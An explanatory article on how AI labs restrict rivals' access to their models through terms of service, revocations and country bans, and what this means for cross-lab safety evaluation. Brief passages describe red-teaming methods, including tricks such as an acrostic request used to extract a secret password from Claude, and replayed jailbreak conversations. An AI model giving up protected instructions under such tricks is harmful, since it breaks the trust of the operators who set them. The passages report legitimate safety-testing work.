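# Restrictions on AI labs' use of rival models and their effects on safety work

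## How AI labs use, and are kept from, each other's models

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to their models to other businesses, some of which are developing their own models. The sellers' contracts therefore forbid customers from using that access to build competing models, and a seller that suspects a breach can cut the customer off. Some AI companies also bar their own engineers from using a competitor's model, even if the competitor would allow it. Most of these rules are motivated by commercial, legal and security concerns, but they also matter for safety research, because researchers at one company sometimes need another company's model to do their work.

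### What a lab sells

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini, largely through its lab Google DeepMind. These labs keep their best models on computers they own or rent and sell access to the models, usually through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the lab's computers, and an answer comes back. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the answers, and Anthropic may not train its models on them or on the requests.

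Because the customer never holds a copy of the model, the supplier can cut off the customer's access by refusing to answer requests. Every request also passes through the supplier's systems, where the supplier can look for patterns it dislikes. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy that nobody can take back.

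Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use the same connection more heavily. An engineer describes a task, and the model reads the relevant files, writes a change, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, often over many steps. The tool sends the model pieces of the engineer's code, so a lab whose engineers use a rival's agent is sending parts of its own software to that rival. Anthropic promises its customers to keep such material confidential, though that may not reassure a cautious lab.

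Suppliers worry about distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer writes many prompts in the area it cares about, collects the strong model's answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor that does it gets an ability another lab paid to develop, in a fraction of the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The attribution is Anthropic's own and rests largely on account metadata and internet addresses. According to Anthropic, a single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it,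 all aimed at one narrow ability, reveal the distillation. A large safety test could look much the same to the supplier.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully, deceptively or unreliably. In one that OpenAI (2025) ran on Claude, the testers put a password in the model's hidden instructions and told it to keep the password secret. They then tried a series of tricks to extract the password and counted how often the model withheld it. One trick was to request an acrostic poem spelling the password. Claude Opus 4's reasoning identified this as a direct conflict with its instructions, and the model wrote an acrostic on the word "mushroom" instead. In another case, the same model printed the password even though its reasoning had identified the request as an attack.

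Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's red-teamers developed whole conversations by hand that coaxed particular OpenAI models into breaking their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to other models. Reusing attacks this way takes little effort, but it is slightly unfair because the conversations probe the weak points of the models they were aimed at, and other models may have quite different ones. OpenAI also warned that the tests are difficult by design, so their failure rates don't indicate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

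Labs report such tests in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI assessed the model for malicious use and loss of control. It also assessed abilities that could serve good or bad ends in three areas: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Why a lab wants a rival's model

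The most obvious reason for a lab to use a rival's model is to write software. Three former Google DeepMind employees told Bloomberg that some teams there use Claude Code, including people working on Gemini, Claude's direct competitor (*Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, published in The Star). One of them argued that the best people should have the best tool, "even inside Google". Safety researchers also write a lot of software, so a better coding agent presumably helps them about as much as it helps their colleagues.

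A lab also wants to know how its product compares with its rivals'. Many engineers in Silicon Valley switch between Claude Code and Codex to see which gives better results, according to Keith Zhai, co-founder of the startup TinyFish. Labs need to make similar comparisons more formally. xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 reaches "state-of-the-art performance" is also a claim about other labs' models, and someone must have run those models to know whether it is true. A lab can copy the scores its rivals publish, but then it depends on how the rivals set up the test.

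Labs also test the safety of each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and both labs disabled or loosened some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. In tests for hallucination, which is when a model states false things as fact, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more. Although each lab had tested its own models for years, OpenAI still thought it valuable to see its models tested in scenarios that someone else had devised.

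Finally, a lab can use a rival's model to test its own. In Anthropic's tool Petri, an auditor model converses with the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the transcript. When Anthropic released Petri, it published scores for five Claude models and eight from other developers. In a later experiment on making the test scenarios more realistic, Anthropic ran Petri on ten models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as an auditor alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded every transcript independently, so one can at least check whether a grade depends on which lab made the judge.

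Safety work and distillation are also hard to tell apart when a lab asks a rival's model to grade answers. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek included requests for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. Anthropic took this to mean that DeepSeek was using Claude as a reward model, a model whose grades steer the training of another. A lab could use such grades to find faults in its own model, which is safety evaluation, or to train that model, which is using Claude to build a competitor. The requests could be identical in both cases, and they are most of what the supplier can see.

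### Three kinds of restriction

Suppliers first restrict the use of their models by contract, mainly through a competing-use clause, which forbids customers from using the model to build or train a competing one. Anthropic's version bars customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", from reverse engineering the services, and from helping anyone else do these things. The clause itself doesn't stop the model from answering prohibited requests, so it works only on customers who want to keep their word, or who fear a lawsuit or the loss of their account.

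Suppliers can also restrict customers directly, by revoking their access or limiting what they get from the model. Anthropic's contract allows it to suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" is breaking the use restrictions. It need only make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it isn't liable for any resulting damage. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, according to a Wired report cited by The Star. For accounts that stay open, Anthropic has built classifiers, small AI systems that flag certain kinds of requests, to detect distillation in its API traffic. In February 2026 it was also developing safeguards in the model itself that would make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic says it aims to do this without making the product worse for legitimate customers. This is difficult because a filter acts on individual requests, and the purpose of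 a request is often unclear.

Under an internal ban, a company forbids its own staff to use a rival's model, or allows it only by exception. Google bars most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns. Meta has gone less far. According to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, Meta set strict limits on how engineers in one division use the two tools, and a memo told some teams to pause tasks that involved them. Meta was building its own coding tool and feared that the rivals' output would get into its training data and put it in breach of their terms. Meta's rule is therefore partly a result of the suppliers' contracts. However, a company can lift its own ban whenever it likes, whereas a customer that has lost access has to wait for the supplier to restore it.

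Governments also restrict access, and in those cases neither lab has a choice. Anthropic's customers may not pass its services on where United States export law or sanctions prohibit it, and Anthropic can end a contract immediately if it believes that serving the customer is illegal. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Although the motive is political, this is a supplier's restriction because Anthropic presents the policy as its own.

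A shortage of computing capacity can look like a deliberate restriction to outsiders. Running large models takes many specialised chips, and suppliers ration them. The Next Web, citing Engadget, reports that Google capped Meta's use of Gemini for coding and chatbots in 2026 and said it lacked capacity. That explanation is at least believable, because Google's own engineers often run into capacity limits on its internal coding tools, according to a former employee cited in The Star. Outsiders have little means of checking it. Even in a real shortage, a supplier must choose which customers to serve first, and it can easily put a rival last.

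### Rivals that own, host and supply one another

Several of these rival companies also partly depend on each other. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon sells its own Nova models, and Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as Claude customers. In its prospectus for the share offering, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

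Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's co-founders keep control of the company. The two companies have more influence through the computing capacity they supply and the sales they handle. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. Google resells Claude even though it bars most of its own employees from using Claude's coding tool.

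Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found in an earlier version of the filing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, though either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

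OpenAI has similar ties to its investors and cloud providers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in the company and was at first its only cloud provider, though that exclusivity has since loosened, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. OpenAI has expanded a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon is thus backing both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware points out. Anthropic has committed to run its models on Amazon's chips for the next decade, according to Amazon's chief executive.

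Some labs are therefore closer rivals than others, and the same contract term will probably affect them differently. Anthropic would think hard before cutting off Google, which hosts and resells its models. It has far less to lose with Meta, a paying customer that is trying to stop buying from it, and it never meant to serve DeepSeek. A safety researcher's access to a rival's model may depend more on these commercial ties than on the merits of the research.

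The harm will also depend on the type of safety work. A researcher who cannot access a rival's hosted model cannot test it. A researcher who has to write test software with a weaker coding agent will probably still finish it, but later. A lab studying its own model with its own tools needs no one else's permission. Most safety work is less clear-cut than these examples, so whether the restrictions prevent it, slow it down or leave it unaffected has to be judged case by case.

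## What the terms of service forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all restrict competing use in their contracts, but the wording varies enough that one supplier allows safety work that another forbids. Some of the clauses, read literally, also forbid things that rival labs are known to do.

### The four clauses

Anthropic defines competition most broadly. Section D.4 of its terms, as they stood on 23 November 2026, applies to any "competing product or service", and model training is only one example. Taken literally, this covers software that isn't a model. Anthropic evidently doesn't enforce the clause that broadly, since in 2025 the coding tool Cursor ran on Claude while competing with Claude Code. The section also includes the words "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" directly after a ban on reselling the service, and it is debatable whether they apply to the whole clause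 or only to resale. This makes little practical difference, because Anthropic can always sign a separate amendment.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services. The clause covers only AI models, so customers may use outputs to build other kinds of competing products. The agreement makes standing exceptions for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided customers don't distribute or sell them, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI kept the clause word for word in an edition that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms of service, the current online agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in place on 21 October.

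Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, forbid using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". The clause covers any use of Gemini for this purpose, whether or not the customer keeps the outputs, but it applies only to developing models. It provides no way to get approval, although a large customer can presumably negotiate its own contract. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were broader, telling users not to "develop machine learning models or related technology" with its services, which would have ruled out even a hobbyist's spam filter.

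xAI's business contract now comes from a company called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In May, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses still named X.AI LLC as the supplier. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, forbid customers to use outputs to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems". The only exception is for training that the customer's order form, the document recording its purchase, expressly permits. This ban has nothing to do with competition. A hospital that trained a small model on Grok's answers to sort its own mail would be in breach. xAI's consumer terms are more conventional and forbid using the service or its outputs to develop competing models or services, as ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* records.

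Anthropic and OpenAI don't define competing, and Google gives only its own products as examples. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the side that wrote it, which would normally help the customer, but Anthropic's contract removes that advantage by treating neither party as the drafter. Customers can't avoid the restriction on competing by buying Claude from Amazon, because AWS repeats it in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the terms for other companies' models on its cloud.

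### Six cases

The table applies the four contracts to six things a researcher at a rival lab might want to do, assuming the lab has no special agreement with the supplier. The entries are interpretations of the contracts' wording, and a supplier's lawyers could disagree with several of them.

| Use of the rival's model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a public benchmark | Probably allows | Probably allows | Allows, with conditions on Google Cloud | Probably allows |
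| Run a safety evaluation and publish it | Probably allows, except for jailbreaks | Probably allows, except for jailbreaks | Probably allows, except for jailbreaks and some preview products | Probably allows, except for jailbreaks |
| Use it as a judge during training | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Train a safety classifier on its outputs | Unclear | Allows if the lab keeps the classifier in-house | Probably allows | Forbids |
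| Have its coding agent write training code | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model on its outputs for alignment research | Probably allows | Probably allows | Probably allows | Forbids |

Benchmarking is the easiest case because it measures a model rather than building one. The one oddity is that OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to put OpenAI's name on their websites or in their media without written permission. Taken literally, this would make many published score tables a breach, though labs publish them at nearly every release.

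A safety evaluation conflicts with the terms of service when the tester tries to defeat the model's safeguards, as much red-teaming does. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Google has a similar rule. Anthropic's Usage Policy, which is part of the contract, has barred jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) without authorisation. In its acceptable use policy, xAI tells users to respect guardrails. A lab can therefore ask a rival's model awkward questions and publish the answers, but it probably needs the rival's consent for a serious attack on the model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had each other's consent for their 2025 tests.

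Terms of service can also restrict publication. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers test products that Google hasn't fully released, but forbid them to show the outputs to anyone else without Google's written permission. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its main agent platform. A lab could run a safety test on a preview product outside that list and then be unable to publish any transcripts.

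All four contracts forbid using a rival's model as a judge during training, since its grades then influence the new model. The contracts are less clear about a lab that uses the grades only after training, to choose which finished version of its model to release. This arguably counts as using outputs to develop a model, which OpenAI's terms forbid. SpaceXSI's terms mention only training, so they probably don't forbid it.

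The contracts differ most over safety classifiers. Suppose a lab uses a rival's model to label a million messages as dangerous or harmless, then trains a small filter on the labels. OpenAI's first exception fits this use well if the filter stays inside the lab. If the lab puts the filter in front of its own chatbot, OpenAI could argue that the filter is commercially available because customers pay for a service that includes it, even though they never receive a copy. SpaceXSI's ban covers the filter in either case. Anthropic has no exception for classifiers. The filter itself hardly competes with Claude, but it is part of a chatbot that does, so whether Anthropic's terms forbid it depends on whether building part of a product counts as building the product.

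Industry practice differs most from the wording of the terms in the use of coding agents. Code is an output, and a lab that trains its next model with that code has used the output to develop a competitor. Yet some Google DeepMind teams reportedly use Claude Code for work on Gemini. Google may have a negotiated contract that permits this, or Anthropic may prefer not to object to a large investor and customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on Codex, but it only warns that generated code may carry other people's licences. SpaceXSI's terms are harder to interpret, since a ban on using outputs "to train" a model might cover only training data, or might also cover a training script. Using an agent to write test software is safer under every lab's terms, because test software isn't a model, though Anthropic could still argue that a lab's safety tests are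 part of building its product.

Alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, often train a flaw into a small open-weight model to study it. They might have Claude or GPT write the flawed examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably allow this because a deliberately damaged model that nobody sells hardly competes with anything, although they might object if the lab later used the same data to train a commercial model. SpaceXSI forbids it unless an order form permits it. Researchers don't need an account to use a rival's open-weight model, but a licence still applies. xAI's 2025 licence for published weights allows research on its model and fine-tuning of it, but bars using the model or its outputs to improve any other general-purpose model. A safety researcher could therefore study how Grok deceives people, but could not use Grok's deceptive answers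 to make another lab's model more honest.

### Google's comparison of Gemini with Claude

Using a rival's model for comparison is hard to separate from using it to build a competing one. In December 2024, for example, TechCrunch reported from internal correspondence that contractors working on Gemini were rating its answers against Claude's. They had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, on criteria such as truthfulness and length. Some noticed that Claude was more cautious. In one case Claude declined to answer, while reviewers flagged Gemini's answer as a serious safety violation for including nudity and bondage. Google said that comparing outputs was standard industry practice and denied training Gemini on Claude. It wouldn't say whether Anthropic had given permission.

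Google's denial leaves the question open under Anthropic's clause, which treats training as only one example of building. If the ratings showed Google where Gemini was weak, and Google then fixed those weaknesses, Claude helped to build Gemini. But by the same reasoning, any lab that reads a benchmark table and tries to catch up would break the clause, and labs clearly don't interpret it that way. A more workable test is whether the rival's answers, or judgements about them, go into the training data. Under that test, a report that Gemini is too permissive about sexual content would be evaluation, while training Gemini on pairs of answers marked with the contractor's preferences would be building.

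### Older bans on publishing test results

Software companies restricted comparisons long before AI labs did. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly phoned the head of DeWitt's department to demand that DeWitt be fired. Oracle then added a term to its licence forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent. Other database makers copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause. Researchers responded by leaving out product names, so academic papers compared new designs with an unnamed "commercial system X" and readers could not tell which product was slow.

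A DeWitt clause lets customers test a product freely but forbids them to disclose the results. It would hinder checks of a rival's safety claims much more than a competing-use clause, which limits what customers can make but leaves them free to publish. Courts have not always accepted DeWitt clauses. In 2003, a New York court found that the software company Network Associates had used deceptive wording to forbid customers to publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent, and ordered it to stop using that wording.

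A milder version survives in cloud computing. As of December 2025, the terms of Google Cloud (2025) let customers benchmark its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let Google benchmark the customers' public products and publish those results. Anyone working for a hyperscale cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, needs Google's written consent even to run a test. The reciprocity condition would suit cross-lab safety evaluations quite well, but the disclosure condition would not, because a red team that published everything needed to repeat a successful attack would let others use it.

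### Whether a court would enforce the clauses

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, doubt that AI terms of use would hold up in court. A software supplier can normally attach conditions to a licence because it owns the copyright and could forbid all copying. But US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and an AI model's answer usually has none. Model weights probably have no copyright either, since an automated process produces them. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also assign any rights they might have in the answers to the customer, and Google promises not to claim ownership. When Lemley and Henderson wrote the paper, no developer had gone further than suspending accounts to enforce its terms.

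Without copyright, the supplier has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer posts thousands of Claude's answers online, a stranger who trains a model on them hasn't broken any agreement. Even a claim against the customer might fail, because contract claims arise under state law, and the US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a telephone directory that had no copyright, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's contract claims against a company that copied public posts, because X was trying to control material that belonged to its users. The second case is more worrying for Anthropic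 and OpenAI because they choose California law for most of their customers, although one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

The argument is weaker against an API customer than against someone who copies public web pages, because the customer opened an account, accepted the terms and paid. The customer also promised not to build a competitor, which is different from promising not to copy, and a court could well treat that promise as an ordinary contract. Trade secret law might also help the supplier, because distillation works in much the same way as the querying in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). In that case a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a competitor could unlawfully take a secret database by sending it huge numbers of automated queries, even though anyone could ask for a single insurance quote.

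California law also voids many agreements that restrain a business from competing. Since *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's courts have judged such agreements between companies by their effect on competition. Under that test, courts would probably be more willing to uphold a narrow ban on distillation than a ban on building any competing product.

Two rulings from 2025 bear on Lemley and Henderson's first step, although neither concerned a competing-use clause. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, which supports that step. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed copyright by training a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries, and Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters had a copyright claim because its editors had written the summaries,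 but a lab whose rival trained on AI-written answers would not have one.

A supplier that won a claim against a customer might not collect much. Anthropic's contract excludes lost profits and caps each side's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, with no exception for breaches of the competing-use clause. A customer that distilled Claude would apparently owe Anthropic no more than those fees. OpenAI's agreement protects it better, because it allows OpenAI to claim lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions and lifts the twelve-month cap for wilful misconduct. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, which sets no precedent, so the law may stay unsettled for a long time. Either company can still ask a court to order a customer to stop the misuse.

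The clauses have more effect outside court than in it, because a large company's lawyers will usually tell its researchers to follow even a doubtful contract. Suppliers can also restrict use without going to court, as Anthropic did by building limits into Claude Fable 5. SpaceXSI may block requests or answers without notice if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking its usage rules. Weak enforceability therefore helps distillers who disregard the terms more than safety teams who take care to follow them.

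### When refusing a rival breaks competition law

In the United States, a rival that is denied access rarely succeeds in arguing that the refusal is illegal. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but since *United States v. Colgate* (1919) the courts have held that a company may generally choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court gave three reasons for its reluctance to make exceptions: companies invest less if they have to share the results with competitors, judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of a forced sale, and rivals who must deal with each other have more chances to collude.

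The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers California listed three requirements for the exception. The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason must be to give up money now to profit later from excluding competitors, and it must already sell the same product to similar customers. An AI lab that cuts off a paying rival could meet the first and third requirements. The second is much harder to prove, because the lab can cite distillation, security or a shortage of computing capacity as its reason.

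The closest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Facebook, which challenged, among other things, the company's policy of denying its API to competing apps. In 2021 a federal judge held that a general policy of refusing access to competitors is lawful, even for a monopolist. He left open whether Facebook had broken the law by cutting off particular apps that already had access, because it had done so in 2013, too long before the case. Never serving rivals is therefore legally safer for a lab than cutting off a rival it already serves.

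European law is somewhat more favourable to the excluded company. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids abuse of a dominant position, and the usual test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access would be an abuse only if the network was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the owner had no objective justification. The network wasn't indispensable if the newspaper had alternatives, even less convenient ones. In 2025 the court relaxed this test for some digital platforms, in a case about Google's refusal to allow a car-charging app on Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a company has opened a platform to outside developers, a refusal can be an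 abuse even if the platform isn't indispensable to the app. Google could still have justified the refusal by showing that the app would endanger the platform's security.

Labs built their APIs for outside developers too, so the Android Auto ruling might help a company whose coding or testing tool needs to run on Claude or Gemini. The ruling fits less well when the customer wants to use the model to build another one. In either case, the complainant must first show dominance. European courts presume it at about half of the market, and American courts usually look for two-thirds or more before finding a monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell leading models, so it would be hard to show that any of them has reached either level. Labs that agreed among themselves whom to refuse would face stricter rules.

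Competition law also gives little weight to safety research as such. A lab that lost access during a cross-lab evaluation would have to show that the loss harmed competition, and being unable to check a rival's safety claims isn't obviously that kind of harm.

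## Suppliers that cut off a rival

In an access revocation, a supplier withdraws a customer's access to its models. This differs from a price rise, which lets a customer keep buying if it pays more, and from a capacity cap, under which the supplier sells a customer less than it wants, usually because computing power is short. A country ban excludes customers because of where they are based or who owns them, regardless of what they have done with the model. Governments can also force a supplier to withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its latest models, Anthropic suspended its customers' access to them following a government order, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

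Real cases are harder to sort, because suppliers tend to give several reasons at once and outsiders have to work out which one mattered.

### Windsurf

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, a coding tool that offered models from several labs, for $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, it gave Windsurf no direct access to the new models. The American Bazaar reported that three other coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have access from the first day. In early June, Anthropic also withdrew most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

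Anthropic first said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said his company had wanted to pay for the full capacity but Anthropic had refused, according to the newsletter item *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed that OpenAI's reported acquisition of Windsurf was the main reason for the cut. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", though he also mentioned limited computing resources. The shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf but not Cursor.

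Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for users on its free plan or a trial of its paid plan. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to ease demand for Claude, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*. Windsurf soon found other companies to run the older Claude models, but its users could reach Claude 4 only by connecting their own Anthropic accounts. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over OpenAI's planned purchase of the company, which never happened. Windsurf's executives went to Google, and the rest of the business merged with Cognition, the maker of Devin.

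### OpenAI's access to Claude

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

Wired also reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing Claude with its own models. The comparisons covered coding and creative writing, but also requests about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

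Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, defended the comparisons, saying it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She called Anthropic's decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Crouse understands OpenAI to be denying that it used Claude to work on its own code, but the statement she quotes doesn't include that denial.

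The two companies may have disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic also described benchmarking and safety evaluation as standard practice and promised to keep API access open for both, so the breach must have been the coding. It isn't clear why Anthropic cut off all access when it objected to one use, though an API connection set up for comparing answers can just as easily be used to write software.

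Crouse and The American Bazaar say that Anthropic offered OpenAI the continued access, but The Decoder says that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for it.

There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic kept the promise. The joint safety tests that the two labs published later that month don't show whether it did, because the labs ran them before the cut-off. Dataconomy reports that a separate team lost access, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba considered the cut-off unrelated to the tests. Fortune (2026) mentioned in March that the labs had at times evaluated each other's models before release. If that is accurate, they have done more testing than they have published, since the 2025 tests covered models that were already public. But Fortune made the remark in passing, without naming the models, and may have misdescribed the 2025 tests. OpenAI doesn't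 seem to have retaliated, since Anthropic was later able to use GPT-5.1 in its work with Petri.

Even if Anthropic fully kept its promise, it would still decide what counts as a safety evaluation. OpenAI's comparisons are as hard to classify as Google's comparison of Gemini with Claude.

### Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on companies in China and some other places. Some of these companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule excludes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a barred region. According to The Decoder, this could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

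In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that the law in unsupported regions can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also feared that these companies would use distillation to speed up their own AI development. The policy was expensive for both Anthropic and the customers it lost. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported a possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions.

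A customer barred by an ownership rule cannot regain access by behaving well, as it could after an ordinary revocation. As written, the rule also applies equally to a Chinese-owned lab that wants to test Claude's safety and one that wants to copy Claude.

The ban didn't end the copying, if Anthropic's later accusations are right. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns through fraudulent accounts, and an ownership rule only stops companies that give their real names. The accusations make Anthropic's original worry look more reasonable, but they also suggest that the ban mainly affects companies that were willing to follow the rules, and that catching the others depends on detecting suspicious traffic.

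### xAI, and then Cursor itself

In January 2026, xAI engineers who used Claude through Cursor found that it had stopped responding. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy "for all its major competitors". VentureBeat quotes his memo, citing the journalist Kylie Robison, who broke the story. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but also thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding product and models.

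Anthropic may have had a stronger reason to cut off xAI than Wu's memo suggests. The Information reported that xAI had spent months training its coding model directly on Claude's outputs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. After the cut-off, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. So the revocation came late and was easy to get around, although it must have been inconvenient.

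SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model at all. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it was not confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

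OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, and it praised the company and didn't accuse it of anything. But their contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Musk said he couldn't care less. According to Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, Truell also said that OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. If the figure is right, Cursor was in a much better position than Windsurf had been, although Truell had an obvious interest in playing down the loss.

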